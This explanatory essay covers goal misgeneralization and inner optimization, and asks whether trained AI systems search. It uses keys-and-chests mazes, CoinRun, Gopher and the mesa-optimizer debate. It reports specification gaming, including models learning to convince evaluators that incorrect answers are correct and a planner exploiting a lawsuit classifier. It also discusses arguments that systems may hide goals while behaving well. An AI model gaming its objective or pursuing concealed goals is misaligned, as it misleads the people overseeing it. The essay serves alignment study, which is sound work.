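# Explaining how trained AI systems depart from their objectives by modelling their search

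## What a departure is, and what it means to explain one by search

A trained AI system sometimes competently does something other than what its designers intended or its training rewarded. One way to explain this is to model the system as a search process, as if it considered a set of options, scored each by some objective, and chose the best it could find within its limits. People often reason about one another this way. Someone who knows what a chess player is after and how many moves ahead she can see has a fair chance of predicting her next move, even if it is a blunder. We need such a model for AI systems because nobody writes down their decision procedure.

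### How training fixes behaviour

Most current systems are neural networks, which use a large collection of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The weights start random. Gradient descent, the standard training method, runs the network on examples, scores the result, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the score, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves it. It repeats this process, often millions of times. In reinforcement learning, which supplies most of the examples below, the network controls an agent in some environment, and the score comes from a reward, a number that the designers attach to certain events. The trained weights implement a policy, a mapping from what the agent observes to what it does.

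The designers write the reward and the training program, but gradient descent produces the policy, without an explanation of how the policy works. The score depends only on outputs, so any computation that produces good outputs can earn a high score.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two different settings of the weights can both score well on the training data and still behave differently on other data. Training may produce either one, depending on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on inductive biases, the kinds of solution that a given network and training method reach most easily. The difference may stay hidden until there is a distribution shift, a change between the situations in training and those that come later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly states that developers cannot fully predict or control how a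 model will behave.

### Three ways to fail an objective

The intended objective is what the designers wanted, and the specified objective is the reward, loss or score used in training. A departure is behaviour that fails to meet at least one of them, and quite different faults can cause it.

Sometimes the specified objective fails to capture the intended one, so a system can score well without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers call this misspecification, or specification gaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but didn't make the answers correct more often.

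In goal misgeneralization, the specified objective is correct, but the system has learned to pursue something else that happened to earn the same score in training. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, so following the partner earned reward. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, steering skilfully around obstacles while receiving repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own past rewards.

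A system may also fail because it isn't capable enough. When the researchers turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

Misspecification is easy to tell from misgeneralization because a misspecified system scores well on the specified objective, whereas a misgeneralizing one scores badly. It is harder to tell misgeneralization from incapacity, since both lead to low reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to calculate the difference. They compare the probability of the observed path if an agent pursuing a goal produced it, averaged over many possible goals, with its probability if a fixed rule with no goal produced it. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the wrong square were goal-directed, and 0.0674 for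 paths that imitated a memorised route breaking down. The researchers generated those paths by script, so the result tests the definition but provides little evidence about trained networks, for which they concede the computation quickly becomes intractable.

### Keys and chests

In 2019 Matthew Barnett suggested a simple game that shows the problem. An agent walks through a maze of keys and chests. It picks up a key by stepping on it, and opens a chest by stepping on it while carrying a key, which uses up the key. The reward depends only on how many chests the agent opens. Keys are scarce during training but plentiful after training.

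An invented level shows the trap in numbers. The maze is a corridor, the agent starts on square 0, and an episode lasts 12 moves. In the training corridor, squares 1 to 6 lie to the right of the start and hold, in order, a key, a chest, a key and three more chests. Two agents can both plan across the whole corridor. One ranks plans by how many chests they open. The other ranks them by how many keys they collect, and heads for a chest only when no keys remain. Both pick up the key on square 1, open the chest on square 2 as they cross it, pick up the key on square 3 and open the chest on square 4. Each opens two chests in four moves, so the reward gives gradient descent no basis for favouring either.

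In another layout, the keys are on squares 1 to 6 and the chests are on the three squares to the left of the start. The chest-ranking agent takes three keys, walks back and opens all three chests by its ninth move. The key-ranking agent collects all six keys, but it has only returned to square 0 when the episode ends, so it earns no reward.

Langosco and colleagues ran the game in a maze. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the trained agent routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although half of those keys could never open anything. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display. The researchers report no failure rate for this game, but their learning curves show much lower reward on the test levels.

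In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests and tested on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. They also mixed some key-rich levels into training. With the standard method, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, the failure persisted until about a tenth of the training levels were key-rich.

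Their explanation of why a few corrective levels may not help starts by scaling the reward so that each level gives between 0 and 1. Let α be the fraction of training levels on which pursuing keys and pursuing chests require different behaviour. An agent that pursues the proxy (the quantity that merely went along with the objective in training, here keys) loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. Training never reaches the exact optimum. If it can stop anywhere within ε of the optimum, and α is no larger than ε, then it may stop at the key-pursuing policy, though the theorem does not establish that it will.

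### CoinRun and the history of goal misgeneralization

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin gives the only reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, but they generally went past the coin without collecting it.

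How often an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether it is pursuing the coin, because anything that runs right will hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program choosing at random among rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. Their paper promotes a company's own remedy and scores the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, but this comparison does not depend on the remedy. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their replication, the agent earned almost the same reward as before. The evidence from Langosco and colleagues is slightly less clear, because their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

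"Run right" was also only one candidate for what the agent had learned, since it could have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just in front of the wall, so two parts of the same network had learned different proxies. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, a far smaller share than the keys game needed, greatly reduced the failure.

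These two papers named goal misgeneralization and were the first to demonstrate it deliberately. Langosco and colleagues first called it "objective robustness failure", then took the present term from Shah and colleagues, who widened the definition from reinforcement learning to any learning system. Under their definition, a system misgeneralizes if it has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour in the new setting fits some other goal. The system need not contain a representation of that other goal.

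One of their cases involves a language model rather than a game. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied, even though the prompt began with instructions to give the value once all the variables were known. Its behaviour fitted a different goal, to ask the user at least one question before answering, and the ten examples were consistent with both goals.

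Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their cases to fail, so the cases show that the failure can happen, but not how often. Later work has turned to prediction. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and compares agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may lead to misgeneralization when the environment is ambiguous between goals.

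### The four parts of a search explanation

Saying that an agent "pursues keys" only begins to explain its behaviour. A full search explanation names the options the system considers, the criterion it uses to rank them, its beliefs about what each option would lead to, and its budget, meaning how many options or how many steps ahead it can consider. Search also needs its own definition. Whether the network compares options internally is a separate question, and according to both founding papers, goal misgeneralization can occur even if it doesn't.

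A toy program in Shah and colleagues, which books flights for a user named Alice, clearly shows all four parts. The options are the flights on a list, and the budget lets the program consider all of them. Its beliefs are three facts about each flight: its cost, its number of stops, and whether it flies at night (1 if so, 0 if not). The criterion multiplies these facts by three weights and adds the results. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The program has to infer the weights from her past bookings, and it arrives at 1, −5 and 2.

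In one past booking, Alice chose a non-stop night flight at cost 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her own weights score these flights −10, −12 and −13, and the learned weights score them 9, 1 and 3, so both criteria pick the flight she took. If the program then has to choose between two non-stop flights, one by day at cost 3 and one by night at cost 9, Alice's weights score them −3 and −12, but the learned weights score them 3 and 11. The program books the expensive night flight, and the error is due entirely to the learned criterion.

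With a neural network, the observer has to supply the parts and see what they predict. Suppose that the criterion of the keys agent is "keys first, then chests", with a budget that covers the whole corridor. The predictions for the invented level then differ from those for an agent that ranks plans by chests:

| Corridor | Chests opened, "chests" criterion | Chests opened, "keys first" criterion |
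|---|---|---|
| Training: 2 keys, 4 chests, 12 moves | 2 | 2 |
| Later: 6 keys, 3 chests, 12 moves | 3 | 0 |
| The same with 15 moves | 3 | 3 |
| The same with 12 moves and the 3 farthest keys removed | 3 | 3 |

A list of the agent's errors would show that it opened no chests in the second of these corridors, and perhaps few in others like it. A reader could reasonably expect more failures wherever keys are plentiful, but couldn't tell from the list that three extra moves would restore the full reward, or that taking keys away would help.

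The forecast depends on the search budget. If the keys-first agent can see only two moves ahead, it still collects all six keys, but on square 6 the nearest chest is seven moves away, so extra time no longer helps. A chest-ranking agent with the same budget would do well in the training corridor, where a chest is never more than two moves away. In the later corridor it would not start collecting keys, because opening a chest from square 0 takes three moves. Its reward would also be zero, but because its search is too short. Searching further ahead would fix that, whereas it would not help the keys-first agent in a 12-move episode.

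The agent's beliefs affect what would stop the hoarding. In training, almost every key opened a chest. An agent that ranks plans by chests but still expects every key to open one would also collect too many keys. Experience of leftover keys should correct that expectation and stop the hoarding without changing the agent's criterion. An agent that ranks plans by keys would keep hoarding despite that experience. The agent's attempts to reach the inventory display suggest that its options included anything on the screen that looked like a key. If so, a picture of a key painted on a wall should attract it as well.

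However, a much simpler rule fits every number in the "keys first" column, which is to walk to the nearest key, or to the nearest chest if there are no keys. An agent following this rule doesn't compare plans. We can distinguish the rule from the search model by giving the agent six moves, one key two squares to its left, and four keys on squares 3 to 6 to its right. An agent that searches six moves ahead for the most keys goes right and collects four. An agent following the nearest-key rule goes left, collects one, and runs out of moves before it reaches another. If the trained agent went left, the search model would have added nothing to the simpler rule.

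## What counts as search

An agent that walks to the nearest key and one that compares every plan six moves ahead will take the same path through many mazes, but only the second is clearly searching. Broadly, search means generating or narrowing down options and selecting among them by a criterion. That definition covers a chess program, a person choosing a flat and arguably natural selection, so disagreements about whether AI systems search are often about how to define search more narrowly.

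### Search inside the system

The standard narrower definition comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

The search space is whatever the system chooses among, such as outputs, plans or strategies. For gradient descent, it is the possible settings of a network's weights. A planning program searches through plans, which it can generate as it considers them instead of storing them all in a list.

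The word "internally" means that the definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on the system's effects. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm, so it isn't an optimizer; the person who designed it did the searching. An ordinary image classifier generally isn't an optimizer either. Training searched for weights that gave few errors, but the finished network just labels images.

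"Explicitly represented" means that the system contains the criterion by which it ranks options. In a hand-written planner, a programmer can point to the line of code that holds this criterion, but the parts of a trained network aren't labelled. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it would be hard to establish whether a given network meets their definition. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plans in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, gives a more concrete checklist of what a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of which states each action leads to, a rule for deciding which states to explore next, and a value function for choosing the final plan.

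Explicit search is search that a system carries out internally, representing both the options and the criterion for choosing among them. An inner optimizer is a trained system that uses explicit search to pursue an objective. Hubinger and colleagues named it a "mesa-optimizer", using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", because it sits one level below the training process that produced it. The name refers to the whole network, not to a small agent inside it. The inner optimizer's objective is whatever criterion gave good results in training, which may not be the specified objective.

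In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why the definition is based on a system's internal workings. A network that searches and a network full of heuristics (learned rules that map situations to actions without comparing options) can behave identically in training, so which one training produces depends on inductive biases. Estimating how often training produces optimizers therefore requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside.

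The definition still leaves borderline cases. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* points out that attention, which a language model uses to weigh many pieces of its input against one another, could technically count as search, though it isn't what people worried about inner optimizers have in mind.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski objected that this definition leaves out many powerful systems. He divided optimization into two clusters, selection and control. A selection process can build and evaluate many candidates, one after another, before it commits to one, so a bad candidate wastes only time.

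A control process acts once and corrects as it goes. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to adjust its course but can fly only one path. Each adjustment affects both the result and the choices that remain. This also makes a controller's success harder to measure. We can compare a selection process's output with a random candidate, but to judge the missile's flight we have to decide which other flights were possible.

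The boundary between selection and control is hard to state exactly. Demski considered defining selection by perfect feedback, but a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and gradient descent still selects even though its feedback is noisy. He also considered defining it by whether earlier choices affect later ones. A gambler can return to any slot machine in a row and find the same odds, yet Demski counts this as control because every pull loses or wins real money. He suggested that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

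Often the same system has to be analysed as both a selector and a controller. A chess program is a controller because it gets one chance at each game, but it chooses each move by selecting among many. Its search can only find moves that are good according to its world model, while its success as a controller depends on what actually happens. A navigation app with an outdated map may succeed at selection by finding the best route on that map, yet fail at control because the route leads the driver to a closed bridge.

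Demski's later essay *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* applies the distinction to trained systems. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner, to achieve an objective, so it is an inner optimizer in the sense defined above. A mesa-controller is any trained system that steers effectively towards an objective. It might search, work like a thermostat, or use a memorised set of effective interventions. Demski includes all of these, arguing that two systems are equally concerning if they steer equally well towards a bad outcome.

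He also doubted that anyone could say where search ends and other methods begin. The spectrum runs from brute-force search over every strategy, through search guided by shortcuts, to methods such as binary search, which rules out half the remaining possibilities at each step. Next comes calculus, which can find a function's maximum without trying any candidates, followed by decision trees and finally tables of memorised answers.

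Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that "mesa-controller" then covers any highly competent policy. Demski replied by excluding totally short-sighted systems, though he was unsure how to define them. Ngo's objection seems right for explaining behaviour, since we learn little about how an agent will fail from knowing that it is good at getting keys.

Demski's essay also offers a different criterion: whether a system represents its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combines the two to act. A system that solves its problems by calculus could meet this criterion without comparing candidate solutions. The criterion is relevant to whether a system's errors will form a pattern. A system with no stored objective might learn one bad habit, but there is little reason to expect the next one to serve the same end.

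### General-purpose search

General-purpose search takes in a problem or goal from a wide range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. This definition covers any method of finding the plan, so it is broader than listing candidates and scoring each one, which is how many people imagine search. People seldom find their own plans by listing.

Suppose a courier has to deliver a cello to a concert hall. There are 16 delivery slots, 8 vehicles and 8 routes, which makes 1,024 plans. A program that lists and scores them has to evaluate all 1,024. A person would first notice that the hall accepts deliveries in only two of the slots, and that only one vehicle has room for a cello. That takes 24 quick checks, one per slot and one per vehicle, and leaves 16 plans to compare.

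*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) describes this as searching over constraints. A single constraint can rule out a huge number of plans without each one being checked. Constraints also break a problem into subgoals. If every route to the hall crosses a river, the courier can work out how to reach a bridge and then how to get from there to the hall.

Each subgoal is a new search problem, so it helps to have one procedure that takes any goal as input, just as a route finder takes any start and destination. NicholasKees and janus call such a procedure retargetable. Even a system with only one final goal could use it for the subgoals.

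Dropping constraints can also help a search. If a system ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path to its destination is a straight line. The length of that line is a rough guide to which corridors to explore first, though the line itself isn't a solution. The same method works for any destination in the maze, so the system can change its goal without learning everything again.

This affects what researchers should look for inside a network. The search might be over constraints or, in chess, threats that any good plan has to deal with. NicholasKees and janus warn that someone who looks only for complete candidate solutions could miss the search entirely. The options may also be compressed. Chess masters remember boards by treating common groups of pieces as single units, which stops helping when the pieces are placed at random.

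### Counting optimization in bits

All these methods reduce many possibilities to a few, and we can count the reduction in bits. One bit halves the number of options. NicholasKees and janus describe a process that finds one solution among 2^N candidates as doing N bits of optimization. More generally, the number of bits is

log₂(options at the start / options left at the end).

Narrowing 1,024 plans to one is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For the cello, going from 16 slots to 2 gives 3 bits, going from 8 vehicles to 1 gives 3 more, and choosing among the remaining 16 plans gives the last 4. Listing and scoring all 1,024 plans also gives 10 bits, so you can't tell from the total which method was used.

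It also doesn't show when the narrowing happened. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the optimization that training does in tuning a system from the optimization that the system does in choosing its actions. A network trained to deliver only to this hall might consider all 1,024 plans each time, doing all 10 bits of narrowing at run time. Training might instead have settled the vehicle and the two slots, which is 6 bits, and left 4 for run time. Or training might have settled everything, so that the network produces the same plan every time without comparing it with others. In each case, an observer would see the same van arrive by the same route.

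The difference appears when the hall changes its delivery hours. A network that chooses its slots at run time can adjust if it receives the new hours, whereas one whose slots were settled in training will keep sending the cello to a locked door. (Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied environments favour leaving more of the work to run time.)

The count also depends on choices the observer makes. Drawing one plan at random from 1,024 narrows the options by 10 bits, but it isn't optimization, so we have to count only narrowing towards plans that do well on some criterion, which the observer chooses. For a controller, the observer also has to judge what else could have happened in order to set the number of options at the start.

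### Five test cases

| System | Explicit search while it acts? | Where the narrowing mostly happens |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | In its design |
| Chess program | Yes | In the program, at every move |
| Lookup table of good moves | No | In the work of compiling the table |
| Ant colony | Doubtful | On the trails |
| Person following a habit | No, until something interrupts it | In earlier choices |

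A thermostat stores a target temperature, so it arguably has an explicitly represented objective, but it doesn't search. It doesn't work out what would happen if it turned the heating on or off. It is a controller that corrects the temperature as the room changes, following a rule that switches the heating on or off based on the temperature reading.

The chess program meets every part of the definition. It generates moves, predicts the resulting positions and ranks them by an evaluation function. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that looking at every possible continuation soon takes too much computation, so programmers use evaluation functions to estimate how good a position is and rules to discard unpromising moves. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way.

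Suppose someone runs such a program on a million positions and stores its choices in a table. On those positions, the table plays as well as the program. Finding the right row is "search" in the everyday computing sense, but it doesn't involve comparing moves. Hubinger and colleagues therefore say that a model that learns the output for every input separately can never be a mesa-optimizer.

The ant colony is the hardest case. Suppose two routes lead to food, one taking two minutes and the other four, and ants leave scent as they walk and prefer the stronger scent. An ant on the short route crosses it twice as often, so scent builds up faster there and draws in more ants, until nearly all of them use it. The colony has tried both routes and settled on one by a criterion, travel time, so it searches in the broad sense. The scent works as a kind of running score, but no ant compares the routes,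 and nothing in the colony represents "find the shortest route" as an objective. The process also resembles control, because every trip on the long route uses up real time.

An ant colony searches by trying routes in the world instead of in a model of the world. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) illustrates the difference with a pile of rocks. Someone who compares rocks directly on a balance depends only on the balance. Someone who records the rocks' masses in a spreadsheet and searches that also depends on the entries being right and on matching the chosen entry to the right rock. Ants avoid the errors an outdated map would cause, but they have to walk a route before they can reject it.

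A person driving to work by her usual route doesn't compare routes, though she may have done so years ago. If she finds the road closed, she may start planning at once, so whether she is searching depends on the situation as well as on her abilities. A trained network could similarly use explicit search on unfamiliar problems and heuristics on the rest.

### Why there may be no search module

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares current networks to a grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. She has no time to search a tree of possibilities, so she relies on heuristics, which often come from longer searches in the past and approximate what a search would find. According to the essay, inner optimization in networks will probably look much the same, with no separate part that a researcher could identify as the search module.

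The argument is that, because of how the networks compute, training should produce a messy collection of heuristics, some of which do parts of what a search would do. A typical language model produces each word or word fragment by passing information once through a fixed number of layers. Tidy search algorithms repeat the same step many times, but a layer cannot repeat itself, so the network would have to learn a separate copy of the step in each layer that used it. A network with *n* layers that managed only *n* steps of tree search would probably do worse than one that used the same space for good heuristics.

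The essay also predicts that a network trained on the knapsack problem, packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, will not rediscover the standard step-by-step solutions. It predicts that GPT-3, an early large language model, uses different internal machinery for chess and for Go, even though one search algorithm could handle both. One commenter replied that networks can do many things at once in each layer, so they may have room for the repeated copies. Another pointed to experiments in which networks appeared to carry out something close to gradient descent internally. The essay's reply was that finding the standard knapsack solution inside a network would considerably change its conclusion.

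The argument is weaker for systems that can repeat steps. The essay says that networks with more recurrence, which feed their results back in, would need a new analysis. The Sokoban network is recurrent, and a language model that writes out its reasoning can also use each line as input to the next.

Engineers can also supply the repetition from outside the network. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes test-time search, in which a tree-search program explores candidate solutions to a single task, guided by a reward, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The combined system runs explicit search even if the network alone doesn't.

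### Effective search

If search can be spread across many interacting heuristics, we may be unable to say clearly whether a network contains it. We can still ask whether a search model predicts what the network does. An effective search is a search procedure that reproduces a system's behaviour, whether or not the system runs it internally. To propose one, an observer specifies the options, criterion, beliefs and budget, and the situations in which the match should hold. For example, an observer might propose that "in corridors like these, the agent acts as if it looked six moves ahead for the most keys".

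Whoever proposes a criterion for a system's search is committed to its predictions in new layouts, and can't choose a new criterion after every surprise. Without that restriction, as Hubinger and colleagues show, even a bottle cap perfectly maximises an objective that gives 1 for whatever the cap actually does and 0 for anything else. That objective fits every observation but is useless for predicting what the cap will do.

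Two systems can have the same effective search but different internal workings. The chess program and the table compiled from it have the same effective search on all million stored positions. But if a programmer changes the program's evaluation function to reward losing pieces, its play changes everywhere. The table has no evaluation function, so someone would have to rewrite it row by row to make the same change. The two also need not match outside the stated range, because the table has no answer for a new position, which the program would search as usual.

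We can also easily find an effective search for something very simple. A thermostat set to 20 degrees acts as if it considered "on" and "off" and chose whichever would bring the room closer to 20 in the next few minutes. The rule "heat when the room is below 20" predicts the same behaviour with fewer parts. If we instead modelled the thermostat as a search that looks three hours ahead, we would predict that it turns the heating off before a sunny afternoon. An ordinary thermostat keeps heating until the room is warm, so the simple rule predicts its behaviour better than this longer search does.

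## Whether training produces search, and whether departures require it

A search model is a sensible first guess about a trained network only if training tends to produce systems that search, or at least systems that behave as if they did. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training will sometimes produce search, and that the result may be a system that competently pursues the wrong thing. Their argument rests on four premises:

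1. A system that has to do well on varied tasks needs complex behaviour.
2. Training favours compact programs over long ones.
3. A search procedure with a short objective is a compact program that produces complex behaviour.
4. The training data settle what that objective is only for the kinds of situation they contain.

If all four hold, training on varied tasks should tend to produce inner optimizers, and some of these will skilfully pursue a different objective in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues gave theoretical reasons for each step but ran no experiments, because they expected inner optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

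### Why varied tasks might favour search

Tic-tac-toe doesn't need search, since a few simple rules give perfect play, but the best chess and Go programs in 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would have to learn something like a tree search of its own.

They explain the difference with a small model that counts optimization in bits. Suppose a task has N different situations, each of which calls for a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits of optimization in total. It can spend them on tuning behaviour for particular situations, or on building a system that does x bits of search whenever it acts, which costs f(x) bits. Training has to spread whatever remains, P − f(x), over all N situations, but the system can apply its x bits of search to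 whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest.

In an invented example, P is 1,000 and each bit of run-time search takes 50 bits of training, so x can be at most 20. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each one 100 bits, while using all the training for search gives each one only 20. With 100 situations, tuning alone gives each one 10 bits, and search still gives 20. The two are equal at 50 situations, where each added bit of search takes one bit of tuning away from each situation.

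Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that many of its assumptions are questionable. The most doubtful is that every situation needs its own policy. The rule "walk to the nearest key" works in many mazes, so training can tune it once for all of them. Variety favours search only where situations differ in ways no shared rule can handle.

### The compression argument

Training may also produce search because a search program can be short. In a maze with 1,000 junctions, each offering a left and a right turn, a program that stores the correct route needs 1,000 bits, one for each junction. A program that explores corridors, backs out of dead ends and stops at the exit might need only 500. If training favoured the shorter program strongly enough, it could produce a general maze-solver from a single maze. Hubinger and colleagues use the same example, though the numbers here are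 invented.

Similarly, nobody could store a move for every chess position, but one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, covers them all. This kind of compression doesn't help when there is no pattern to exploit, as when a classifier has to learn randomly assigned labels.

There are several reasons to expect training to favour compactness. Designers often add a penalty on the weights, or make parts of a network share them. A network of limited size has to use its space efficiently. Networks also fit simple functions more readily than complicated ones, even without a penalty. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, 2024) found that this preference is present before gradient descent begins. A network with random weights generally computes a function that is likely to generalise, which is far less true of functions drawn at random. But the compression argument needs a preference for short programs,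 and this evidence is only about which functions networks compute.

Hubinger and colleagues also point out that gradient descent moves by small improvements, and half a search algorithm may be no better than none. Training could therefore miss a searching network that would have scored very well, because every path to it leads through networks that score badly.

### What search costs at run time

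In the maze, reading out the stored route takes 1,000 steps, while the exploring program may also go down hundreds of dead ends before it finds the exit. Critics of the compression argument say that it leaves out these extra steps because its idea of simplicity comes from human programmers. Programmers like short code because it is easy to write and check, and their time usually costs more than the computer's.

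The standard formal measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, also doesn't count running time. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it until it happens to be in order. For ten different items, this takes 3,628,800 shuffles on average.

With gradient descent, by contrast, the designers fix the number of layers, the arithmetic in each layer and the available memory before training starts, so a shorter program doesn't make the network any smaller. Any computation used to compare candidate plans could instead be used to run better heuristics. On this view, training will rarely produce search unless its bias toward compact programs is much stronger than anyone has shown.

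Hubinger and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They proposed that penalising a program's length favours inner optimizers and penalising its running time disfavours them. The critics in effect claim that, in present networks, the limit on running time outweighs the pressure towards short programs. That claim is weaker for recurrent networks, which have longer to finish a computation.

Defenders of the argument reply that the objection applies only to search that evaluates many candidates. General-purpose search can work mostly through subproblems and analogies, so it need not waste much computation. But this broader definition also includes methods that calculate an answer directly, so a network's success at solving problems becomes weaker evidence that it compares plans.

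The two sides also disagree about how far heuristics can go. Defenders of search argue that heuristics alone could not produce inventions such as the steam engine without a very long period of trial and error. Their critics give more credit to language and imitation, which let people accumulate discoveries that no individual could have made. Both sides can cite game-playing programs. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, examines tens of thousands of positions before each move. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a complicated strategy game, better than nearly all people, very probably without searching in this way.

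AlphaZero's network is a difficult case even with the tree search switched off, because training teaches it to imitate the results of that search. It may therefore make the same kinds of errors as a system that searches, without searching itself.

Other critics doubt that compression favours search at all. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, denies that program length is the kind of simplicity that matters for networks. In her view, the relevant bias comes from how designers choose the random starting weights, and it favours low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. If she is right, this simplicity is a property of a network's behaviour, and we can't directly infer from it how the network works inside. For example, when moving one wall in a maze changes the whole correct route, any system that answers correctly must change its whole route too, whether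 or not it searches. The bias should matter more outside the training data, where it favours policies that change less abruptly.

Some defenders of the compression argument concede that nobody understands search or the biases of networks well enough to make the argument formal. They also doubt that a general search procedure saves space in present architectures, though they expect it to do so in future ones that work differently.

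Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that it is inefficient to separate a search procedure from a short objective. A system that could pursue any goal it was given would have to keep information that its present goal doesn't need, and it couldn't rely on shortcuts that work only for that goal. They add that a network trained as a whole for one task generally does better than one assembled from reusable parts. A procedure that accepts any goal can also handle subgoals, which may outweigh these disadvantages. How often it does is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with the task.

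### What the training data leave open

A network that searches needs a criterion, and the training data may not determine which one it learns. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In those mazes, a criterion that gives 1 for reaching anything red would always match the reward. If the agent later meets blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might reliably head for one or the other.

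Sometimes the data show what the reward depends on, but training still can't use that information. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else can turn it on. The reward arrives only after the delay, which shows that it depends on the lamp and not on the button. But an agent that ranks plans by button presses and an agent that ranks them by lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. Gradient descent scores what they do, so both get the same score.

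A proxy may even have an advantage over the specified objective, because it saves calculation. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, which selects for spreading genes. If people cared only about that, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about pain takes much less calculation. It is also simpler to specify, since the senses register pain directly and early humans had no way to detect DNA. Limits on running time therefore make any search that training produces more likely to aim at a proxy, though they also make training less likely to produce search at all.

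Hubinger and colleagues also claim that most inner optimizers that do well in training will have the wrong objective, since many objectives fit the data and only a few of them are right. They count the possible objectives and treat them as about equally likely. Belrose and Pope criticize the same kind of reasoning in Joe Carlsmith's related argument that trained systems may behave well only to serve hidden goals, and their objection applies here too.

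They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that fits those 992 gives wrong answers to the rest. Judging by the number of such functions, one would expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on new ones, but in practice such networks generalise.

Training can also reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on all other data. On new data, these networks scored below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet their weights were close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5%.

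One repair is to count settings of the weights instead of functions. Far more settings may produce a simple function than a complicated one, which would help explain why networks generalise. By the same reasoning, a simple proxy could be more likely than the specified objective. But the repaired argument depends on how many settings lead to each objective, and nobody has measured that. In CoinRun the agent did learn the proxy, but including a small share of corrective training levels greatly reduced the failure. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training produces wrong objectives simply because they are more numerous.

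### Search without coherent pursuit

Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system enough structure for us to expect a coherent objective. In a footnote, they said it was unclear whether search was either necessary or sufficient for that.

Belrose and Pope argue against sufficiency with the example of an imaginary hospital planning system. A language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system searches, and its internal objective is to avoid lawsuits. If N is very large, they expect it to pick plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because the classifier was trained on records of ordinary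 medical plans and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score.

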